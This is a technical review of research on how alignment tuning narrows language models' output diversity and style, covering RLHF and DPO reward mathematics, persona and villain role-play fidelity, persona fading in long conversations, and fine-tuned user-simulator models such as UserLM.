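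These models differ in training data as well as size, and the studies measure different things, so the results don't show that larger models lose more at DPO. DPO also caused most of the narrowing in OLMo 32B's stories, but that result concerns style, while the others concern meaning or predictability. According to *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of finished outputs differently. Two researchers could therefore attribute the narrowing in the same model to different stages and both be right, if they measured different kinds of variety.

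*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving a man called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The paper also cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

Some of the uniformity is deliberate, because developers also choose a default voice for their assistants and select or write examples in it.

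### The case against RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) is the usual source for the claim that RLHF reduces diversity more than SFT does. In it, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but only slightly. This smaller effect is closer to what people mean by a house style, since it persists across subjects.

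Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, not with the base model, so their diversity results wouldn't show any loss of variety that SFT had already caused. Their finding is therefore compatible with the Olmo results, in which SFT often narrowed the style most. The finding also comes mainly from summarization tasks. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity between RLHF and SFT, perhaps because the measures suit short outputs better.

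Kirk and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and used the reward model to pick the best, without any further training. From one post to another, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, so the reward model's preferences alone don't explain the narrowing across posts. However, picking the best of 16 summaries shifts the output toward those preferences less than a full training run does.

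Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) later found the same drop from SFT to RLHF in four models with 1B to 7B parameters (*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In Gemma 7B, the share of distinct word sequences in a set of summaries fell from 0.36 to 0.12.

### How a reward narrows a model's output

In RLHF, training raises the reward but also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before this stage, $\pi(y)$ its probability afterwards and $r(y)$ its reward. Training tries to maximise

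$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model drifts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

The best possible $\pi$ turns out to be

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

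$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is fixed, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

The exponential turns modest differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose a model can answer a prompt formally, casually or in dialect, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

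| Style | Before | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Before × $e^{r/\beta}$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.50 | 1 | 54.6 | 27.30 | 0.909 |
| Casual | 0.35 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 2.59 | 0.086 |
| Dialect | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.005 |

Training reduces the share of answers in dialect from about one in seven to one in 200. The effective number of styles (the exponential of the entropy) falls from 2.7 to 1.4. These rewards are invented, but the reward models that scored translated African American English below standard English would push a model in the same direction.

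SFT trains a model to imitate examples, and a model that did this perfectly would reproduce their mix of styles. If the examples were split 50/35/15 among three styles, its answers would be too. SFT therefore narrows a model's style when the examples are narrow, but training on a reward, as in RLHF, can narrow it even when every style is well represented at the start. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, so it can narrow style in the same way.

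Multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ makes dialect rare but never impossible, so a prompt or fine-tuning that raised its odds enough could bring it back. However, the formula describes only probabilities for one prompt and doesn't show whether changing the weights also makes the remaining dialect worse.

Real training doesn't always follow the formula, either. When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, the summaries of each post became less varied. Under the formula, a heavier penalty should preserve more variety. In the example, doubling $\beta$ to 0.5 would leave 1.9 effective styles instead of 1.4. But the formula gives the end point of perfect training, which their training evidently didn't reach.

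The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity even though they were trained without a KL penalty, which in theory should eventually leave a model giving only the highest-scoring answers. Two likely reasons are that training stopped long before that point and that automatic checks of maths and code don't directly reward any particular style. Even so, the version trained on code tests kept less diversity (88%) than the one trained on instruction following (99%).

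### A preference for familiar text

Even a reward that treated all styles as equally good might not leave them equally common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text, and that this bias passes into the reward. They use the base model's probability as a measure of familiarity:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

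Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the earlier result gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, training raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose the three styles are equally good and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.25, so the power is 2. Squaring 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 and rescaling gives 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06. Dialect loses more than half its share even though it is as good as the other two styles.

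To test for the bias, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. Each pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. The team then measured how predictable each answer was to two large base models, including Llama 3.1 405B. When an answer was one standard deviation more predictable than its rival, its odds of being rated more helpful were 42% to 47% higher.

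This is good evidence that raters prefer predictable answers, but it is less clear that the preference is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is better organised, and a base model may assign the better one a higher probability. The size of the effect in training is also uncertain. The estimates of $\alpha$ (0.57 and 0.65) use average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they don't carry over directly.

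The problem remains when developers replace human raters with a model. *Verbalized Sampling* also tested comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. Five base models with 4B to 70B parameters gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 58% to 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The familiarity bias explains why a model's most common style would crowd out the others. It is a weaker explanation for why instruct models write in a style that is uncommon in their base models, using several times as many participial clauses. Sharpening favours what is already likely, so the new habits probably come from SFT examples or from rewards for particular features.

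### Does tuning only select from what was there?

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis is a milder explanation of the narrowing, in which tuning may just select one part of the range of styles a model learned in pretraining. Two later studies support this idea, but neither shows what happens to the rest of the range.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on open-ended questions. The chat model's answers to the same question were more alike. On controversial questions, for example, the average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long, and they usually covered both sides of an issue, while the base model usually took one. When a base answer contained information that the chat answer lacked, GPT-4 generally rated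 the base answer as unhelpful. Much of the useful variety that had been spread across several base answers therefore appeared within each chat answer.

This is reassuring about the information a model's answers contain, but not about the style they are written in. One answer can present both sides of an argument, but it can't be both formal and slangy throughout. If a model used to answer formally half the time and in slang the other half, and now always answers formally, making its answers longer doesn't bring back the slang.

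Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model imitate the chat model without any training. They gave it a few of the chat model's answers as examples, along with hints about which words to use. Its answers were as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's were to one another, and the method also worked with Mistral. The base model could therefore already write in the assistant's style. But tuning could still have removed the base model's other styles, so this result doesn't establish whether an instruct model can still write slang.

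Yang and colleagues found that alignment tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from 8B to 70B. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 options to 1.2. They suspected that the selection works mainly by teaching a model to begin in a certain way, such as with "Sure", which leads into predictable text that the base model could already write.

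In a "nudging" experiment, the 70B base model of Llama 3 wrote most of each answer, but Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied the next word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these nudges came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly, so a few words in the assistant's style were enough to narrow what a much larger model wrote next.

Inserted text doesn't always have this effect. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped in both base and aligned models before falling again. The experiments included no comparison with openings in other voices, so a few words of slang might narrow the base model's output just as much, towards more slang.

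If openings have that much influence, starting an instruct model's reply in another voice should restore some of its range. The Gemma model trained to stay calm fits this prediction, since it continued an already distressed reply with more distress. But an opening only helps if the model can continue it well, and the nudging experiment didn't test whether an instruct model can.

*Verbalized Sampling* provides more direct evidence that prompts can recover variety. Its method is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. A model asked for one joke will usually give the most typical one, but a typical list of jokes contains different jokes. In tests on Tulu 3 70B, a model with public checkpoints from each training stage, the base version scored 22.5% for diversity. After DPO, the model scored 5.3% with ordinary prompts and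 about 15% with the new prompt, or two thirds of the base model's level. Much of the variety was evidently still available and could be recovered without further training.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly reports that when instruct models had to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of calls gave the same option, even though the models could describe the right distribution. A model can thus retain information about a range of answers that its individual replies don't reflect.

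These results are less promising for small models and for style. Larger commercial models gained one and a half to two times as much diversity from the new prompt as their smaller versions did, and less capable models sometimes wrote worse answers. The main diversity score also measures meaning. The prompt was better at restoring varied content than an ordinary writing style. When the team simulated people deciding whether to donate to a charity, it brought the variety of their wording close to the human level, but the replies still had a higher reading level than real people's.

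### Changing what training rewards

If the training objective causes narrowing, changing the objective should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this by modifying ordinary RLHF to give a bonus for unusual choices. A small network predicts the language model's next internal state, and the bonus grows with the prediction error. The bonus applies only when the model picks something other than its most likely token, and it shrinks as the network's predictions improve on that kind of text. The usual reward still applies, which discourages nonsense.

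The table shows the share of distinct word sequences among ten summaries of the same Reddit post.

| Model | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with bonus | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 36% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.292 | 51% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 8% |

The reward model's scores matched or slightly exceeded those from ordinary RLHF. Since both methods used the same kind of data and base model, this is good evidence that the objective causes some of the narrowing in small models. But the bonus avoided only 6% to 18% of the loss in diversity of meaning, so it mostly produced different wordings of similar summaries. Some of those wordings might differ in style, but the study didn't measure that.

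Yang and colleagues also found that, in the open-source RLHF models, a version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers caused less narrowing than ordinary DPO. They suggest that fresh answers expose the model to possibilities that a fixed set of preference pairs leaves out.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) changes the goal more radically by training models to cover a range of valid answers and adapt to examples in the prompt. On text tasks from sources not used in training, the tuned models adapted as well as their base models in 28 comparisons, better in four and worse in one. Ordinary instruct models struggled to adapt. In all ten comparisons, the Gemma and Qwen instruct models were also worse than their base versions at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

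So further training doesn't have to make a model less adaptable, and the training objective makes a large difference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that existing models don't always collapse, and that some produce more varied output than the human text they should match. Increasing the variety of those models' output would make it less like human text.

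The *Spectrum Tuning* results are also evidence that the narrowing is more than a change of default. If an instruct model had kept its full range, examples in the prompt should steer it about as well as they steer its base model. They often don't, which suggests that ordinary tuning weakens a model's response to examples, even where the knowledge behind them survives. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping both models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that switches between a base model and its aligned version from token to token, using the base model for variety and the aligned one for quality. This improves the trade-off between variety and quality, but the system needs both models whenever it generates text.

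## Can an aligned model still play a character?

Playing a character is harder than writing casually because a model has to combine a voice, traits and behavior, sometimes through a long conversation. If alignment tuning changed only the model's default behavior, the model should still play a character well when the prompt is clear, but return to the assistant's habits when the prompt loses influence. Most studies of persona prompts include only instruct models, so they show how well these models play characters but not how much tuning changed that ability.

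### Villains

Villains should be the hardest characters for a model trained to be harmless. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested 18 versions of large chat models, none of them known to be small. They selected 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*. Each model received a character profile and a scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A language model then looked for lapses from the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score is

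$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the ratings, $D_m$ is the highest single rating, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks.

| Moral level | Share of the source collection | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

The largest drop was for egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily malicious. Egoists are more common than paragons in the collection, so a shortage of them in fiction probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

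The models scored 0.59 points lower when playing villains than when playing paragons. One extra minor lapse lowers a score by at least 0.5 points, so the gap is equivalent to only about one small mistake. Four fewer turns of dialogue would lower the score by about as much.

Among villains, the traits with the highest penalties included "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52). Yi and colleagues argue that models fail at these traits because the traits conflict with training to be honest and helpful. But loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74, although loyalty doesn't conflict with that training. Even loyal paragons had a higher penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33). Penalties also varied far more between individual villains than between traits. The penalty was 3.88 for John Beecham, the killer in *The Alienist*, but only 1.11 for H. P. Lovecraft's Old Whateley,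 whose listed traits include "paranoid", "manipulative" and "malicious".

The models' mistakes reveal more than the trait scores. In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers try to outmanoeuvre each other. GLM-4.6, which played villains best, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and shoving. It could evidently write hostility, but it replaced the rulers' patient deceit with open anger.

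Yi and colleagues take the Claude models' low villain scores as evidence that strong safety training makes it harder to play villains. However, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored even lower, and the study didn't test base models or measure how much safety training each model had. Heroes also resemble the assistant more than villains do, so a model that ignored its instructions would play Valjean better than Joffrey even if it had lost no ability to play either.

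*When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) is a more direct test because it compares models before and after additional training on ethical values. This training made replies in harmful personas less harmful, including in the 8B version of Qwen3, but it also made the models less faithful to nearly every type of persona. DPO made Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models safer still but reduced their faithfulness further. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because making a cruel character less cruel changes the character.

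### Do detailed personas blur together?

Only one of these studies compares base and instruct models on persona prompts. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more detailed descriptions make personas more distinct. The personas started with only an age and a gender, and the researchers then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each persona answered questions on topics like advertising, web design and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity during the answers to get one position per persona, then calculated the average distance between all pairs of personas.

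Their percentage for "persona manifold collapse" is the fall in this distance between the simplest and the most detailed descriptions.

| Model | Two attributes | Five attributes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruct | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, instruct | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
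| Llama 3.2 90B, instruct | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that alignment amplifies the collapse. The percentage fall in distance between personas is larger after tuning in all three families, but mainly because the instruct models' personas start much further apart. With five attributes, the instruct personas are about as far apart as the base ones, or slightly further. There is good reason to use percentages, since distances inside two different models aren't strictly comparable, but a larger percentage fall doesn't mean that the instruct model's characters end up less distinct.

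In all three instruct models, about four fifths of the fall came from a single step, adding education to age and gender. The length of the description doesn't seem to be responsible, because the distances didn't consistently shrink when descriptions of the same attributes ranged from 12 to about 2,050 tokens.

The team's test of behaviour is more informative. It checked whether groups of people who disagreed strongly in surveys also disagreed strongly when a model played them, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match. On political opinions, the correlation fell from 0.30 in the base model to 0.26 in the instruct version for Qwen3 8B, and from 0.14 to −0.12 for Qwen 72B. It was −0.26 in both versions of the 90B Llama. On moral dilemmas, the instruct versions scored lower in all three families, though only by 0.01 for the Llama. Tuning may have made the models worse at representing different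 groups, but the base models were already poor at it.

More detail in a persona prompt can also make a simulation less accurate. When simulated customers predicted which marketing emails would get a high click rate, those with only an age and a gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 59% for those with detailed customer profiles. These tests measure opinions and predictions, so they don't show whether the personas sounded different from one another. Xiao and colleagues found that training models specifically for role-play worsened "persona collapse", by which they mean the clustering of a whole simulated population.

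### Characters that fade

A model may start in character but not stay in character. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven instruct models. Three were small (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and an 8B Nemotron), and the others were larger models from the same families and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The persona description appeared once, in the system prompt. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, in others.

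Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. The team cut it at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions at each. A language model scored most of the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with one researcher's.

The characters' style, knowledge and consistency got worse as the conversations went on, and did so faster when the user wanted practical help. In a personality test, the characters moved away from their intended traits and towards those of the same model with no persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished a character from the plain assistant fell by 41%. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a TV show with talk of blood and broken lives, but after 102 rounds it refused.

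This pattern suggests a strong default more than a lost ability, because the models could still play a witch in the first round. The study doesn't show that alignment tuning causes the fading, because it tested no base models and a long conversation could dilute any instruction given only at the start. However, all the conversations fit within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to the persona description.

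Few users would see the full effect, because these conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat. But larger models lost less fidelity, so the effect matters more for small ones. It might help to renew the instruction at every turn, as the "director" did for the simulated cancer patients, but those conversations lasted only 15 turns.

### Assistant habits in simulated users

Developers often test chatbots on simulated users, but assistant models have difficulty playing ordinary users. Unlike real users, who get frustrated and leave, simulated users tend to stay polite and cooperative until they finish the task. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this bias inside models, mainly the instruct version of Qwen 3.5 9B.

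They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots. The model reflected on each conversation $d$ twice, once as the user and once as the assistant, and the team recorded its internal state $h$ at the start of each reflection. The role vector is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \left(h(d,\text{user}) - h(d,\text{assistant})\right)$$

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the topic's effect. The vector pointed away from most of the 20 assistant traits the team examined, particularly "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", although the relationships were fairly weak.

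Adding the vector to the model's internal activity changed its style substantially. The model wrote requests for help with tasks such as assembling furniture, with no instruction to sound like a user. A language model scored these requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information they gave at once. The average rose from 1.51 to 3.76 with strong steering, and fell to 1.05 with steering in the opposite direction. Strong steering worked better than a prompt asking for a message like a user's. The 9B instruct model could therefore write like a casual user, but an ordinary prompt didn't fully bring out that style.

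Steering helped much less with imitating particular people. In another test, the same 9B model played students in maths tutoring sessions, and a language model rated how closely each conversation resembled the real student's.

| Method | Writing style | Interaction style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 2.10 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| Basic instruction and strong steering | 2.33 | 3.13 | 2.73 |
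| Detailed student profile | 3.26 | 3.61 | 3.43 |
| Detailed profile and real message length | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.50 |

The profile described how the student wrote and behaved, so it gave the model information that steering couldn't. Even so, the result shows how much a good prompt can achieve with a small model. With the same detailed prompt, the much more capable GPT 5.4 scored only slightly higher, at 3.59.

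Strong steering also made the model exaggerate students' doubts and mistakes. Real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages, compared with 39% for the unsteered model and 57% for the steered one. They made mistakes in 10% of their messages, compared with 13% for the unsteered model and 25% for the steered one. When Jeong and colleagues combined strong steering with a profile of the student's writing style, overall similarity fell from 3.49 to 3.20, because the general "user" voice obscured the student's own.

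Activity along the vector also declined during simulated conversations of 20 to 40 messages, so the user's role may start to weaken long before the hundredth round. The vector shows how an instruct model represents the two roles, but the team didn't examine base models, so the study can't show whether alignment tuning created the imbalance between them.

### Following a persona is also learned

Persona prompts may work only because of alignment tuning, as *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* argues. On this view, the prompts can only amplify behaviour that survives later training. The paper's best evidence comes from two models, with 7B and 8B parameters, that were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, mainly on reasoning, code and science. After this training, an expert role-play prompt hardly changed the 8B model's role-play score (6.55 to 6.60) and slightly lowered the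 7B model's (6.95 to 6.75).

Among ordinary instruct models, the same kind of prompt raised the role-play score of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.67 to 7.75 but lowered Mistral 7B's from 8.60 to 7.05. Most of Llama's gain did not depend on the particular persona, since its average score across 12 personas, including experts in maths and coding, was 7.62. The paper tests no base models either, so it can't establish that the ability begins with alignment tuning.

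*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly that training can weaken or strengthen a small model's ability to play a character. The researchers used different methods to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same school maths problems, then measured how consistently each copy kept to assigned personas outside maths.

| Training on maths | Persona consistency |
|---|---|
| None | 3.19 |
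| SFT | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 3.06 |
| SFT with personas in the prompts, ordinary solutions | 2.88 |
| SFT with personas in the prompts, solutions rewritten in character | 3.31 |
| RLVR with personas in the prompts | 3.41 |

SFT on ordinary maths solutions damaged role-play the most, although nothing in the data discouraged it. RLVR did little damage, and it improved consistency when the prompts included personas. The improvement is surprising because the reward depended only on the answer to the maths problem.

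Oh and colleagues explain how a reward for correct answers can still affect style. If $\pi_0(s)$ is the probability of style $s$ before training and $\mu_s$ is the model's chance of solving the problem in that style, then the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_0(s)\left[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\mu_s\right]$$

where $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty for changing the model. Suppose a model writes like a textbook half the time and like a small child the other half, and solves 80% of problems in the first style and 40% in the second. With $\beta$ at 0.25, training raises the textbook's share to 66%. Even if $\beta$ falls almost to zero, the share can't exceed 67%, because the odds can shift only by the ratio of the success rates. A reward for formality itself has no such limit. This fits the small loss from RLVR, although the formula treats style and reasoning as separate,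 which they aren't in a real model.

These experiments tested extra maths training, not the original alignment tuning. But they show that training on narrow examples can make an 8B model worse at playing characters, and that a modest change to the training can leave it better at this than it was before the extra training.

### What a prompt can recover

The wording of a persona prompt makes a large difference. Konnelly and colleagues compared the stylistic specifications for their eight customers with ordinary descriptions, which used adjectives, motives and example phrases. The specifications also included rules against the assistant's usual habits. The table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the intended and actual order of the personas, averaged over the features.

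| Model | Ordinary description | Stylistic specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The OpenAI and Claude models followed the specifications fairly well. Compared with the ordinary descriptions, the specifications helped most with features that an assistant normally leaves out. GPT-5 mini used no internet abbreviations such as "lol" with the ordinary descriptions, but used them largely as intended with the specifications. The specifications also corrected three models that had used capital letters most for the wrong personas. Politeness, which is already common in assistant responses, barely changed.

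The rules against assistant habits explain part of the improvement, since GPT-5 mini lost just under a third of its gain without them.

The Gemini models and Gemma hardly responded to either kind of description, and more reasoning didn't help. Yet the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fourth-best villain score in Yi and colleagues' test. The versions differ, but the contrast suggests a model can act out a character's traits without adopting a distinctive voice. Konnelly and colleagues didn't test any models known to be small, and they say they can't determine whether alignment limits how faithful a persona can be.

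Prompts are therefore good at adding features to the assistant's voice, particularly ones a writer can specify and count, such as capitals, abbreviations and hedges. They can also shorten messages and produce a recognisable character at the start of a conversation. They are worse at removing politeness and cooperation, sustaining a character through practical tasks, and making a villain deceitful instead of merely angry. A longer list of attributes also doesn't reliably make simulated people differ as real people do.

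The most promising kind of prompt for a small model is a detailed description of how one particular person writes and behaves. The 9B model's results with student profiles are hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment tuning removes the ability to play a character. But prompts haven't produced a voice that stays natural and lasts without constant reminders, and fine-tuning would have to do better at both.

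## Does fine-tuning on in-domain text give a small model its voice back?

Prompts can make an instruct model sound like someone else for a while, but the assistant's habits tend to return. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new voice should last longer, and most studies that try it report that the model sounds more like the people it imitates. But the model may only have exchanged one narrow voice for another, so this result doesn't show that it has its voice back. Only one study in this section tests an untuned base model, and it does so on a single measure.

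### Training a model to write the user's side

That study is also the most thorough. Developers usually train a model to write the chatbot's side of a conversation, but Naous and colleagues trained theirs to write the person's side. They took real conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, including one prompt template that appeared in 81,196 conversations. This left 343,951 for training, and they kept other users' conversations for testing.

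GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, without the details. The team then fully fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B to create models they call UserLM. They trained the models to write the user's first message from that summary, and each later message from the summary and the conversation so far. They also trained them to produce a special marker where the real user had left. Training the 8B model took 227 hours on four GPUs.

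For comparison, they prompted instruct models to act as users. They made a serious attempt at this, telling the models to make occasional typos, put in little effort and spread their request over several messages. All figures below are percentages, except the score for ending conversations, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM 1B | UserLM 8B | People |
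|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 0.2 | 3.3 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Word variety across opening messages | 81.3 | 74.4 | 90.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Word overlap with the stated goal | 24.0 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 3.5 | 1.4 | 56.8 | 63.5 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 63.3 | 38.9 | 91.3 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the user's goal | 78.1 | 71.0 | 93.6 | 94.7 | – |

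In the test of staying in role, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer, which a real user wouldn't know. GPT-4o broke role and tried to answer in about 61% of tests. GPT-4o mini did best among the prompted models, staying in role in 80%. Being a more capable assistant therefore didn't make a model better at simulating a user, but UserLM did improve on all six measures as it grew from 1B to 8B.

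The detector scores show that UserLM doesn't write like an assistant, but they don't show that it writes like a person. The same detector rarely flagged base models' texts in Anand and colleagues' study, so an untuned base model might have scored well here too. The UserLM team didn't run one through these tests.

Word variety has a different weakness, because two opening messages about different tasks will share few words whoever writes them. Another experiment avoids this by comparing conversations about the same task. UserLM 8B and GPT-4o each played the user in ten conversations about each of 65 maths and programming tasks. For two UserLM conversations about the same task, 71% of the combined vocabulary appeared in only one of them, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. UserLM's conversations also varied more in length. Its shortest conversation on each task averaged 2.1 turns and its longest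 averaged 6.7, compared with 4.0 and 5.4 for GPT-4o.

Some of that variety came from filtering, though. In early trials, UserLM 8B began too many messages with "I", "You" or "Here" and sometimes repeated an earlier message word for word. The team blocked those openings and discarded the repeats, along with any message of more than 25 words. They used these filters only in this experiment, so the figures in the table don't depend on them.

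GPT-4o also played the chatbot in these conversations. It solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to UserLM being a more realistic user. This is plausible for programming, where the success rate fell from 70% to 63%. In maths it fell from 85% to 46%, but UserLM mentioned only 76.5% of the facts in those problems, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. Every fact was needed to solve the problem, so much of the drop may come from omissions that a real user would eventually correct.

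### A better start, but not a better user

Naous and colleagues repeated the training with the instruct versions of the same models as the starting point.

| Measure | 1B, from instruct | 1B, from base | 8B, from instruct | 8B, from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 53.8 | 79.0 | 56.5 | 80.2 |
| Word variety across opening messages | 89.0 | 90.9 | 89.0 | 94.6 |
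| Word overlap with the stated goal | 8.4 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 45.2 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 63.5 |
| Staying in the user's role | 91.1 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Keeping to the user's goal | 98.0 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 94.7 |

Fine-tuning raised the 8B instruct model's detector score from 0.2% to 56.5%, so it removed a lot of the assistant's style, but the base model reached 80.2%. The instruct models were slightly better at keeping to their goal, perhaps because they had already been trained to follow instructions.

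This comparison comes close to testing whether alignment tuning changes a model's default voice or removes its ability to use others. If alignment tuning had only set a default, a third of a million conversations in another voice should have reset it, and the two versions should have ended up about the same. They didn't at either size. In *LIMA*, by contrast, 1,000 examples were enough to give a 65B base model an assistant's style. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that an assistant's voice is easier to add than to remove.

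The instruct models may still have been able to write like users but been held back by stronger assistant habits, and longer training might have closed the gap, so the result doesn't prove that tuning erased anything. The larger assistant seems to have been harder to convert into a user model. On conversations from PRISM, a dataset that wasn't in the training data, the user models that started as instruct models had a worse perplexity at 8B (27.3) than at 1B (18.5). Among those that started as base models, the larger one did better.

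Lower perplexity means a model better predicts what real users wrote. The untuned models' perplexity is inconsistent with the idea that base models already write like chatbot users and that alignment tuning makes them worse at it.

| Model | WildChat, no goal given | WildChat, goal given | PRISM, no goal given | PRISM, goal given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 37.7 | 29.1 | 84.0 | 53.5 |
| 1B instruct | 26.1 | 16.1 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
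| 8B base | 98.3 | 48.1 | 90.0 | 40.9 |
| 8B instruct | 26.2 | 21.4 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| UserLM 1B | 8.3 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 10.3 |
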